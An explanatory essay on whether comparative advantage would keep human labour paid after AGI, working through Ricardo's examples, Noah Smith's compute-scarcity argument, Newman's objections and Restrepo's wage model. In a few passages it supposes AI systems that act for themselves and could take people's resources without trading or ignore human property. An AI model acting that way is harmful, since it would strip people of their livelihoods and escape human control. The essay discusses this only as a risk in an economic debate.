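# Whether comparative advantage would sustain human welfare when AI systems face limits on energy and computing power

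## Comparative advantage and the question it raises about AI

Comparative advantage is the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than another producer. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative a producer gives up when using a resource. Economists use comparative advantage to explain why countries, firms or people can gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo set out the principle in 1817 with an example about cloth and wine.

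Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every kind of work people do, given enough compute. Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems in a given period. If these companies succeed, it is not obvious why anyone would keep paying people to work. One reply is that there should still be paid work for people, because comparative advantage does not require them to be better than AI at anything. Critics accept the principle but doubt that it ensures people would earn enough to live on, or that it would apply at all to AI systems powerful enough to take resources without trading for them.

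### Absolute and comparative advantage

A producer has an absolute advantage when it can make something with fewer inputs than another producer. Econlib (2026), an economics website, gives the example of a weaver's workshop in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master weaver is faster than the apprentice at every task, including winding yarn onto bobbins. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because winding would take the master away from the loom, where only a master can keep up the pace the merchant demands. So the apprentice has the comparative advantage in winding, even though the master has the absolute advantage.

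Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues that trade would not protect people from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person or human institution), but it uses standard arithmetic to illustrate the gain from trade. In its example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, make hotdogs and buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch, so Freedonia has an absolute advantage in both goods.

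Suppose each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hotdogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania spends 30 and 20, or 50 in all.

Whether trade can improve on this depends on how many buns each country gives up to make one hotdog. In Freedonia, a hotdog takes 36 minutes and a bun takes 16, so making one hotdog means making 2.25 fewer buns. In Sylvania, a hotdog takes an hour and a bun takes 40 minutes, so making one hotdog means making only 1.5 fewer buns. Sylvania is slower at making hotdogs but gives up fewer buns for each one, so it has the comparative advantage in hotdogs and Freedonia has it in buns.

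If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns in 8 hours and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, it saves an hour, because those hotdogs would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania saves 5 hours, because it spends 15 hours making the extra hotdogs instead of 20 hours baking the buns. Both countries end up with the same food as before for less work.

| | Buns given up per hotdog | Hours without trade | Hours with trade |
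|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 2.25 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 1.5 | 50 | 45 |

The price in this exchange, 2 buns per hotdog, has to lie between the two countries' opportunity costs. If Sylvania asked for more than 2.25 buns, Freedonia would do better making its own hotdogs, and if Freedonia offered fewer than 1.5, Sylvania would do better baking its own buns. Both countries gain at any price between those limits, but comparative advantage doesn't determine where in that range the price falls, which decides how the gains are split. For the same 30 buns, a price of 2.25 would save Sylvania almost 7 hours and Freedonia nothing, while a price of 1.5 would save Freedonia 4 hours and Sylvania nothing.

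Countries can also take the gain as extra goods. In the OpenStax textbook chapter *What Happens When a Country Has an Absolute Advantage in All Goods*, the United States needs fewer workers than Mexico to make either shoes or refrigerators, but its advantage is much larger in refrigerators. When the United States moves six workers into making refrigerators and Mexico moves ten into making shoes, combined output rises from 9,000 to 9,500 pairs of shoes and from 25,000 to 28,500 refrigerators.

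Both countries gain from trade only if the stronger producer's lead differs from one good to another. If Freedonia were exactly twice as fast at making both hotdogs and buns, making a hotdog would mean giving up the same number of buns in each country, and neither would gain by trading. An identical lead in every task is improbable when there are many kinds of work and the two producers are as different as people and AI systems, so this condition is the least serious difficulty.

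### What the result depends on

Neither side does worse by trading than it would do alone, because a side that stood to lose would refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that this assumes each side is able to refuse, which requires that it own itself and keep its resources if it declines. The essay imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. The dictator would still want an efficient division of labour between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on the dictator's preferences.

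CORE Econ's *The rules of the game*, a chapter of another economics textbook, describes a case of this kind. Bruno owns a piece of land and can use force to make Angela farm it. She produces 46 bushels of grain in an eight-hour day. Bruno keeps 31 and leaves her 15, just enough to stop her from risking escape or revolt. She is therefore no better off than with her next best alternative, which economists call her reservation option. Economists would still call the arrangement efficient, because no change could make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Bruno cannot take all the grain, because Angela would starve and he would lose her work. Her ration therefore depends on his wanting that work, or at least on her being able to resist.

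As Yudkowsky notes, the arithmetic also assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist. Sylvania has its 45 hours to offer whatever happens. The figures leave out the food its workers eat and the land they live on, as well as the possibility that someone else could use that land more profitably.

Ricardo's own example also depends on capital and labour tending to stay in their home country. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he supposed that a quantity of cloth took the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, while a quantity of wine took 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal was better at making both, but it still gained by making wine and importing English cloth. Ricardo added that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if the capital and labour that England used for cloth moved to Portugal, so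 that Portugal made both goods. He thought people's reluctance to leave home or send their money abroad prevented this. He did not expect comparative advantage to preserve industry in the less productive part of a single country, where capital moves easily from, say, London to Yorkshire.

The trade economist Ronald Jones made the point more precise in *Comparative and Absolute Advantage* (1980) by modelling an industry that needs local labour, which cannot leave the country, and a second input that goes wherever it earns most. Comparative advantage in labour still affects where production happens, but so does absolute advantage in using the mobile input. A country that gets more output from each unit of that input can outbid its rival for it, and may win the industry even if its comparative labour costs are less favourable. The model applies loosely to AI, because people cannot turn themselves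 into computing hardware, whereas the owners of land, energy and capital can often move these resources from supporting human work to supporting AI.

### How wages are set, and what it costs to live

Most people trade with the rest of the economy by selling their labour, so the gains from trade reach them mainly as wages. In a competitive market, a wage depends on the worker's marginal product, the extra output an employer gets from one more unit of labour. OpenStax's *The Theory of Labor Markets* gives the example of a worker who makes two widgets an hour, each of which sells for $4. That worker brings in $8 an hour, so a profit-seeking employer will pay at most $8. An employer who offered $5 would risk losing the worker to a rival offering $6, and competition would keep raising the wage until it reached the $8 that the worker adds.

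That value usually falls as an employer takes on more people, because they share a fixed stock of equipment. In OpenStax's example, the first worker adds four widgets an hour, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. At $4 a widget, those additions are worth $16, $12, $8 and $4. If the wage is $8, the firm hires three workers. If many more people look for work, the wage has to drop before firms will hire them all.

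AI could raise or lower wages. Better tools raise a worker's marginal product, as a computer does for a typist. But the wage also depends on the price of what the worker makes. If AI-run factories cut the price of a widget to 50 cents, the worker who makes two an hour would add $1 of value an hour instead of $8, even with the same skill and effort.

The employer's calculation does not include the worker's rent and grocery bill. The subsistence wage is the lowest wage that buys what a person needs to stay alive, and it depends on the prices of food, shelter and fuel. Ricardo's "natural price" of labour was broader, since it had to support a family and included comforts that custom had made essential. He wrote that an English labourer of his day would have thought a wage too low if it bought only potatoes and a mud cabin. He accepted that the market price of labour, the wage employers actually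 pay, could fall below the natural price.

Ricardo also expected wages to recover from such a fall, either because demand for labour would pick up or because privation would reduce the number of labourers until those who remained were scarce enough to command more. Money wages can also rise while the amount of food they buy falls. In one of his illustrations, a labourer earns £24 a year when wheat costs £4 a quarter (an old measure of grain), enough to buy six quarters. Wheat then rises to £5 and the wage to £25, and the labourer can afford only five.

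### Gains from trade, living wages and living well

Arguments about AI and comparative advantage involve three separate questions: whether there are gains from trade between people and AI systems, whether the resulting wages cover the cost of living, and whether people survive and live well. People often answer one of these as if it settled the others.

A small change to the hotdog example shows how the first two differ. Suppose Sylvania's people can work only 40 hours and need 30 meals, each a hotdog in a bun, to stay alive. On their own they can make 24. Trading at 2 buns per hotdog, they can have between 26 and 27, and even at the most favourable price Freedonia would accept, they would have fewer than 28. Trade gives them more food at each of these prices, but not enough to survive.

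Writers on different sides of the AI debate accept this distinction. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that the principle leaves some human labour valuable but does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise argues that no economic law ensures as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any given threshold. When a reader of the optimistic essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* objected that guaranteed work might not pay enough to buy food, its author agreed. The author's case for high wages rests on further claims, such as that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and that those who grow richer from it will spend money on things people make. Those claims may well be right, but they need separate evidence.

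People can live well without earning a living wage. Children and many retired people already live on income they do not earn by working, and a society with very productive AI could in principle support everyone that way. Conversely, a person whose wage is adequate today may fare badly if someone can seize their land or if food prices rise faster than their pay.

### Who owns the AI, and what is scarce

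The answers also depend on who is trading. In one kind of future, people own the AI systems and receive the income from them. The economic conflict is then between people who own a lot of AI and people who own little or none, and governments can intervene with taxes, transfers and property law. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noah Smith, 2026), an economics blogger's defence of the view that scarce compute could keep human work well paid, explicitly assumes this kind of ownership. In another kind of future, AI systems act for themselves and control their own resources. People can then decline a bad bargain and keep what they have only if the AI systems respect human property or someone can make them do so. The hotdog arithmetic is the same in both futures, but there is much less reason to accept its assumptions in the second.

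The remaining issue is what limits the amount of AI. An AI-specific limit restricts how much AI can run but does not directly restrict people. The main example is the supply of chips, which people do not need in order to think or do physical work. If chips are the only limit on AI, a chip used for a routine job is unavailable for more valuable work, so people may keep the routine job even though AI would do it better. A shared limit applies to something that both people and AI systems need, such as energy or land. Smith acknowledges that the owners of AI could then bid up the price until other people could not afford fuel or even food. Which kind of limit applies depends partly on policy. Energy is a shared resource, but a law capping how much of it data centres may use would work as an AI-specific limit.

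## The argument that scarce computing power keeps human work paid

Noah Smith published *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in March 2024 and reposted it in 2026 with a new introduction. He accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people can, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work, much of it similar to what they do now, because AI depends on scarce computing power and human labor does not.

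### From limited compute to human jobs

In the Lancashire workshop, the apprentice had a job because the master could not weave and wind bobbins at the same time. A company can run many copies of an AI at once, but Smith argues that computing power limits AI in a similar way. Every use of AI requires some, and only a finite amount exists at any moment, however fast companies build data centres.

As AI learns to do more kinds of work, the same compute has more possible uses. Compute goes to the tasks where it adds the most value, and people do the rest, including many tasks that AI would do better. Smith adds that an economy with so much AI would be extremely rich, so this work could pay well. If output per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich customers would not hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

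His main example is a doctor. One unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. But the same unit could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The human doctor gives up far less by seeing the patient, because nothing else she could do with the hour is worth nearly as much. The AI therefore does the engineering and she sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

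Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built a web tool that divides work in this way between ten people and ten AI systems. The AI systems are much better at everything, but total output is still highest when they do the research and people do things like making furniture and giving therapy. In a reply beneath his post about the tool, Krier acknowledged that comparative advantage is not enough for human flourishing and that people would also have to rely on other mechanisms. The tool also fixes the number of AI systems at ten, but a company that profited from ten would probably build more.

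### What the doctor would earn

Smith does not calculate the doctor's wage, but his figures imply a ceiling on it. In an hour, she produces a fifth of what a unit of compute would produce in the same job. If she charged more than the cost of a fifth of a unit, a clinic could get the same care for less from AI. This ceiling is her replication cost, the full cost of having AI do the work that one person does. With compute at $2,000 a unit, it is $400. She earns at most $200, because that is all her appointment is worth, but her pay could rise to $400 if patients grew richer and bid up the price of care.

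Suppose companies build more data centres. Engineering firms take on their most valuable projects first, so each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. Once an extra unit adds only $1,000 in engineering, it is worth as much in medicine, and its owners start selling it to clinics too. From then on AI does both jobs, and the doctor's hourly wage is a fifth of the price of a unit of compute. At $1,000 a unit, she still earns $200. If the price falls to $100, a clinic can offer an AI appointment for $100, and an hour of her work is worth $20. She is as good a doctor as before, and medicine is still her comparative advantage. The economist Pascual Restrepo also finds, in a formal model, that the value of the compute that could replace a worker limits what the worker earns.

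How bad a wage of $20 would be depends on what else has become cheaper. An hour of her work buys a fifth of an AI appointment whether compute costs $1,000 or $100, and the same would be true of anything else AI could make from compute alone. But if land kept its price, an hour's pay would cover only a tenth as much rent as before.

### Whether more AI makes compute more valuable

Smith expects compute to become more valuable as AI becomes more abundant. When a reader objected that AI would become cheap, as microchips and solar panels had, Smith added a reply to the essay. He argued that more AI means more output and therefore more income, which people have to spend on something. That spending raises the price of AI's most productive uses and makes it more wasteful to use AI for anything else. He concluded that AI's opportunity cost rises "without limit" as AI produces more value, and that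 no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant.

Smith is right that comparative advantage would survive. As long as owners have to choose between uses, compute has an opportunity cost, and people can do some work at a lower opportunity cost. But the opportunity cost of compute need not keep rising. It is what a given unit would earn in its next-best use, and that can fall while the economy gets richer. Suppose incomes double, and customers now want twice as much compute at $1,000 a unit. If companies have meanwhile built ten times as much, they will have to cut the price to sell it all. Smith explains why demand would grow but does not show that it would outpace supply.

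Supply also responds to price. If a unit of compute sells for $2,000 and costs $100 to build and power, companies have a strong reason to keep building until the price is close to $100. The wages Smith has in mind would require a much higher price. If one unit of compute does five hours of a human doctor's work, it would have to sell for at least $10,000 for the doctor to earn $2,000 an hour.

Better AI makes each unit of compute more useful, but it can also lower the doctor's pay. Suppose a new model gets ten times as much medicine and engineering out of every unit. The doctor's hour then replaces only a fiftieth of a unit, so she still earns $200 only if the price of compute rises tenfold, from $1,000 to $10,000 a unit. Buyers would pay that much only if appointments and engineering designs kept their old prices despite the extra supply. That could happen if demand grew enough, but comparative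 advantage does not ensure it.

Smith himself recommends *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a formal model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages fall sharply. In his summary, wages can rise enormously while a few tasks remain that only people can do. When machines take over the last of these tasks, human labour abruptly changes from a complement to AI into a poor substitute for it, and wages collapse, though not to zero. Smith notes that innovation could raise them again in the long run. He takes the model as support for the view that people never become obsolete, but it gives much less support to the idea that their work would be highly paid.

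### Wages that adjust to keep people employed

In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, the economist Josh Hendrickson (2026) gives a different reason to expect that people will still have jobs: wages can fall. In his opening example, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. A new technology then makes Adam ten times as productive at both. He still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, while Betty gives up only 2, so she should still grow the bananas.

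Betty is safer than most workers because she can go back to growing 10 carrots for herself if Adam offers her a bad price. Workers who own no land and live by selling their labour do not have that option, so how they fare depends on the wage.

Hendrickson gives a rule for when an employer will choose a person over AI. Call the wage *w* and the price of a unit of compute *c*. In a given task, a worker produces *L* and a unit of compute produces *A*. The employer hires the worker if

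*w* / *L* < *c* / *A*,

that is, if the worker costs less per unit of output. For Smith's doctor, *A* is five times *L*, so she gets the job if her wage is less than a fifth of the price of compute, the same ceiling as before.

Hendrickson argues that even if AI improved at every task, prices would adjust so that people kept some of the work. If prices stayed the same, AI would eventually be cheaper for every task. But employers would want more compute and less labour, so wages would fall relative to the price of compute until some tasks were again cheaper to give to people. Running more AI agents would have a similar effect, because every agent needs compute. He also expects new kinds of work to appear, since a larger economy supports finer specialisation and cheap labour encourages firms to look for uses for it.

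This is a good argument against the idea that AI would leave people with nothing to do. It is less reassuring about pay, because falling relative wages are part of what keeps people employed. Hendrickson rejects the fear that everyone will lose their jobs, but he accepts that comparative advantage would be little comfort if everyone lived at subsistence. He therefore looks at how firms choose between investing in automation and creating new tasks for workers. How well workers do then depends on which investment brings the higher return, and comparative advantage does not determine that.

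### The quality of human work and the cost of managing it

The calculations so far treat human work as equal in quality to AI work, only slower. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman (2024) objects that human work would often be worse as well as slower. Few patients would want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and performing more operations would not make up for the added risk in each one. A delivery company would likewise have reason not to let a person drive its vans if an AI drove better. In many jobs, the worker uses valuable materials or equipment that an AI could put to better use.

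Newman also points to the overhead of dealing with people. An AI could finish many jobs faster than it could explain them to a person, even before counting the effort of finding someone suitable and agreeing on a price.

One of the essay's readers replied that people would still be cheaper, because the AI systems would be busy with work such as fusion research and curing disease, and their owners would want enormous sums to divert them to ordinary work. This reply is stronger against some of Newman's costs than others. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI uses 0.05 units of compute to instruct the doctor and check each hour of her work, and that her mistakes cost $30 an hour more than an AI's would. The most a clinic could afford to pay her per hour is then the value of the compute she saves, minus the value of those 0.05 units and the $30.

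| Price of a unit of compute | Most a clinic could pay her per hour | After supervision and mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $270 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $120 |
| $100 | $20 | Nothing (a loss of $15) |

Mistakes that cost $30 matter little when compute is expensive, as the reader's reply implies, but they make the worker not worth hiring even for free when compute is cheap.

The cost of supervision by AI is harder to overcome, because it rises with the price of compute. If managing the doctor took 0.25 units of compute an hour and her work saved only 0.2, employing her would lose money at any compute price. This is Newman's case of a job that takes longer to explain than to do. People could avoid some of these costs by supervising one another, or by moving to work where instructions are short and mistakes do little harm. But if many people moved into the same few jobs, wages there would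 probably fall.

Newman's third concern is that jobs might change too quickly for people to keep up. Smith shares this worry. He imagines AI taking over medicine and then, ten years later, becoming so valuable elsewhere that the work returns to people. By then, medical schools would have declined for lack of students. Newman complains that Smith mentions this problem without letting it affect his main conclusion. People could still have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but they might not be trained to do it.

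### Limits that apply to AI but not to people

Smith's argument depends on an AI-specific limit, such as a shortage of compute or a law restricting data centres. He restates this condition in the 2026 repost. He has never claimed that high-paying jobs are guaranteed, and he complains there that most readers missed this.

A shortage of energy alone would not be enough to keep human work paid, because the owners of AI could outbid other people for it. Smith compares this to what happened to horses after motor vehicles arrived, and to a famine in nineteenth-century India. He suggested in 2024 that compute might stay scarce for other reasons, such as the rising cost of chip factories.

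Smith commented on a shorter version of Newman's objections, and the two then discussed the matter by email. The emails, which appear in Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024), are mostly about whether compute would stay scarce, and leave aside the quality of human work and the cost of managing people. Newman asked why someone who cared only about producing more wealth would use resources to support human workers rather than to make more chips. Farmland could hold solar panels, for example, and the electricity that lights people's homes could power the construction of factories. He thought the investment would pay for itself fairly quickly.

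Smith replied that this resembled a familiar classroom example in which one person owns all the world's resources and everyone else starves, which can still count as efficient. Comparative advantage would protect people only if the amount of compute anyone could build were limited, so that taking people's energy would not produce more compute.

Newman agreed that compute is always limited in the short term, but asked whether companies would eventually overcome the limit by investing in ways to turn energy into compute. Smith answered, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations." He also agreed that if the newest type of chip factory became too expensive, companies could keep building the previous type, which weakens his suggestion that the cost of factories would keep compute scarce. Compute is finite at any given moment, but it would have to stay scarce for decades to keep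 human wages high for that long.

By the end, the two agreed on most of the practical conclusions. They expected plenty of work for people if a natural obstacle or a law, such as Smith's proposed cap on electricity for data centres, limited the amount of AI. Governments could instead distribute wealth so that people did not need jobs. If none of these things happened, many people could become very poor, but both men thought that outcome was avoidable.

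Smith added that people would face this danger only if AI could replace the full range of human skills. AI does not yet do so, so current employment cannot settle the disagreement. Smith (2026) describes human labour as "alive and well" in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, but he is describing an economy in which people can still do some things that AI cannot.

Newman told Smith that he did not expect a serious natural limit on AI. Even if one arose, or governments imposed one, their agreement that there would be plenty of work does not settle how much the work would pay. If the limit still let the price of compute fall to $100 a unit, Smith's doctor would earn $20 an hour.

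## Wages in a model where only computing power and human skill are scarce

Long-run human wages would depend on how far the price of compute falls relative to the prices of the things people buy, a question Smith and Newman did not settle. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who studies automation, works out an answer for an economy in which compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. He wrote the chapter for a conference that asked economists to take the arrival of AGI as given. In his model, people keep earning positive wages, and their total pay ends up at least as high as before AGI. But wages stop growing as fast as the economy, and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

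### Work that people or compute can do

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. People can do every kind, and so can AI if it has enough compute. The compute that AI needs to match one unit of human work, which he calls α, differs from one kind of work to another. The total amount of any kind of work is then

*X* = *L* + *Q* / α,

where *L* is the human labour that goes into it and *Q* is the compute. If AI cannot do the work at all, α is infinite.

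Output depends on the amounts of all these kinds of work. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. He also assumes competitive markets, in which workers and owners of compute receive their marginal products.

His first premise is that the economy develops AGI, so α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, though it may stay very large. He includes physical work by counting the energy that machines need as part of compute. He also includes social tasks, because he thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He suggests that few people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. His second premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without bound.

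Restrepo then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, must expand or become unboundedly valuable for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics, can stay fixed in quantity and bounded in price as the economy grows. He accepts that the boundary will depend on what people want in future. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the model, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the distinction partly in terms of satiation. They suggest that the world may need only so many live concerts, but there is always more of the universe to explore.

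### An example with two tasks

Suppose, for example, that output is √(*X*₁*X*₂), where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the amounts of two tasks done, and that there are 100 people who can do either task. AI needs 1 unit of compute to match a person at task 1 and 100 units at task 2, so people have the comparative advantage in task 2. Both tasks are bottlenecks, because if one stayed fixed while the other grew, an extra unit of the fixed one would become more and more valuable.

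Without AI, 50 people do each task. Output is 50, and each person earns 0.5. The first units of compute go to task 1, and people move to task 2. Once there are 100 units of compute, AI does all of task 1 and people do all of task 2.

More compute now raises wages, because every unit of task 2 has more of task 1 to go with it. With 10,000 units of compute, output is √(10,000 × 100), or 1,000. The 100 workers receive half of it, so each earns 5.

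At that point, using AI for task 2 as well becomes worthwhile. An extra unit of compute adds 0.05 to output in task 1, so moving 100 units out of task 1 reduces output there by 5. Those 100 units would do one unit of task 2, which is also worth 5. If workers asked for more than 5, employers would use AI instead. The wage therefore stays at 5, however much more compute the economy adds.

| Units of compute | What AI does | Output | Wage | Price of a unit of compute | Labour share |
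|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 50 | 0.5 | – | 100% |
| 100 | Task 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2,500 | Task 1 | 500 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | Task 1, and about to start task 2 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | Both tasks | 50,500 | 5 | 0.05 | 1% |

### Why AI does not leave task 2 to people

With a million units of compute, output is much higher if AI does some of task 2, even though its comparative advantage is in task 1. Under complete specialisation, AI would do a million units of task 1, people would do 100 units of task 2, and output would be 10,000. When AI does both tasks, output is 50,500. Restrepo makes the same point in conference slides, using bread and wine. If AI made only bread and people made only wine, bread would become abundant while wine stayed scarce.

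Restrepo notes that Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialise completely. In the textbook case with two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its opportunity costs set the price at which the goods trade. AI is the large country here. People still specialise in task 2, as comparative advantage implies, but AI now does some of it too.

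This result comes from the growing quantity of compute. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a 2026 theory paper, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It models a job as a sequence of steps, in which the cost of using AI for one step depends on whether a person or AI does the steps next to it. Even if a person has a large comparative advantage in one step, it may be cheapest to have AI do that step as part of a longer chain.

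### Why wages stop rising

Once AI does both tasks, a person doing task 2 is worth exactly as much as 100 units of compute, because that is how much she frees for other uses. People and compute then form a single pool of resources. With a million units of compute and 100 people, the pool is 1,010,000 units. Because of constant returns to scale, doubling the pool doubles output, so output is always the size of the pool times a fixed number, here 0.05. In general,

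*Y* = *p* × (*Q* + *C*),

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *p* is the price of a unit of compute in terms of goods, and *C* is the compute it would take to replace all the workers. The formula counts each person at the job in which replacing them takes the most compute, since that is where they are most useful.

When AI did only task 1, more compute raised the value of each person's work. Now the contributions of compute and labour add together, so an extra person raises output by the same amount whether there are a million units of compute or a billion. The wage is therefore *p* times the compute that the worker saves, which in the example is 0.05 × 100 = 5.

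The same ceiling applied to Smith's doctor, but Restrepo also explains why the price of compute stops falling. New compute can always expand every kind of bottleneck work at once, so each addition is as useful as the one before. The doctor's pay might still fall from $200 to $20, but in an economy where land and energy aren't scarce, the things she buys would become cheaper too.

The wage settles at a level that depends on how uneven AI's abilities are. In the example, it is half the square root of the ratio between the two compute requirements, 100 and 1, which gives 5. If AI improved at task 2 until it needed only 4 units, the wage would be 1. If it needed the same amount for both tasks, the wage would be 0.5, as it was without AI, because AI's lead over people would be the same in both tasks and there would be nothing to gain from trade. AI progress in the work that people do best therefore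 lowers their pay, while progress in other work raises it.

The model doesn't put the wage in dollars, but Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, derives the same kind of ceiling and calculates it with prices from 2024 and 2025. He assumes that a widely used AI chip, the H100, rents for $2 an hour and that a leading AI model needs one chip-hour to do an hour of skilled office work. An equally productive person whom AI can fully replace could then earn at most $2 an hour. Under other assumptions about chip prices and productivity, the wage ceiling set by leading models ranges from $1 to $10 an hour.

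These figures are illustrations and a poor guide to wages after AGI, because chips rented for $2 an hour when AI could not yet do most human work. If it could, employers would compete to rent chips, and the price would probably rise. The essay *why compute might get 10x more expensive* discusses a price of $20 an hour.

### What happens to the labour share

In the example, total wages stay at 500 once compute passes 10,000 units, while output keeps growing. The labour share, *C* / (*Q* + *C*), falls from half at 10,000 units to about 1% at a million, and approaches zero as compute grows. If half the workers stopped working, output would fall by half in the economy without AI, but by only about 0.5% in one with a million units of compute. Restrepo's title refers to how little output would then depend on human work.

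Restrepo puts current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, and he cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. At that capacity, people would receive almost none of total income if they were worth only as much as the compute in their brains. But today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people, so the labour share could remain large for a long time after AGI is invented. However, AI might need much more or less compute than a brain does for the same work.

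Seth Benzell, one of the podcast's two economists, gave more than a 90% chance that the labour share would fall a long way within a century of AGI, from about 60% today to perhaps 5, 10 or 20%. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would drop below 1%.

Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. In the example, the share falls from 100% to 50% while the wage rises tenfold. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that a falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019. It also finds that wages peak at a certain labour share, so automation that pushes the share below that level reduces pay.

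The ceiling also applies to wages for supplementary work. Suppose the two-task economy also has musicians who can do nothing else, and that imitating an hour of their playing would take 100 units of compute, which could earn 5 elsewhere. If audiences will pay only 3 for the hour, nobody has a reason to replace the musicians, and they earn 3. If their pay rose above 5, AI would be cheaper. Restrepo thinks that much of today's work might survive in this way, because it would pay too little to be worth automating.

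### The argument from a zone without AI

Restrepo's most reassuring result is that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a representative 1% of workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and organising their work as people did before. With constant returns to scale, they would produce 1% of the old economy's output, which equals 1% of the old wage total because all of that output went to wages.

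The rest of the economy would lose the output these workers had been adding, which in a competitive market equals their pay, or 1% of the current wage total. If current wages were lower than the old ones, the move would add more output than it removed. But a competitive economy already produces as much as its resources allow, so no move can raise output. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before. In the example, two people who left for the zone would produce 1 unit between them and give up wages of 10.

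The argument is valid, but it applies to total pay, not to each person's pay. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people can do only task 1 and the other 50 can do only task 2. Without AI, everyone earns 0.5. With a million units of compute, a person doing task 2 earns 5, while a person doing task 1 saves one unit of compute and earns 0.05. Average pay has risen about fivefold, but half the people earn a tenth of what they did before. If the subsistence wage were 0.2, the people doing task 1 could not live on their pay.

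Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that workers today already benefit from partial automation and might lose by moving to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers their marginal product.

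Andrey Fradkin, Benzell's co-host, called the idea that people could simply recreate their old economy "ridiculous". Benzell objected that the model leaves out the equipment people need to be productive, which investors might stop building if AI offered a better return. Restrepo acknowledges that the zone would also have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Benzell still put the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI at about 70%, and the chapter barely changed his mind.

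*Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) gives some support to Restrepo's conclusion, using a model that does consider investment. It shows that new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, under assumptions Caselli and Manning consider plausible. Like Restrepo's, this result is about averages.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

The route to AGI could matter more to people alive at the time than where wages finally settle. In one of two extreme cases Restrepo compares, AI systems can already do the work, but compute is too scarce to use them for it. Employers adopt AI for each kind of work only when compute becomes cheap enough. The table above shows such a path, with the wage rising steadily from 0.5 to 5. In Restrepo's more general version, people with a particular skill may see their pay decline for a while as AI takes over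 one of their tasks and they move to another. But pay never drops suddenly, and total wages keep rising.

In the other case, compute is plentiful but AI lacks an algorithm for some task. Suppose the two-task economy has a million units of compute, but AI cannot yet do task 2. Task 2 is then very valuable and only people can do it, so each person earns 50. A company then finds an algorithm that does task 2 for 100 units of compute. Output rises from 10,000 to 50,500, but the wage falls by nine-tenths, from 50 to 5. Restrepo's guarantee still holds, because people earn ten times what they did before AI.

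This helps explain why wages collapse in the model that Smith recommends, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). The basic version assumes that a unit of capital does exactly as much of any automated task as a unit of labour. People earn high wages while AI still cannot do some of the work. Once it can do everything, they have no comparative advantage left, and their wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. Wages in Restrepo's model can fall similarly, but they settle at a higher level if AI remains much worse at some tasks than at others.

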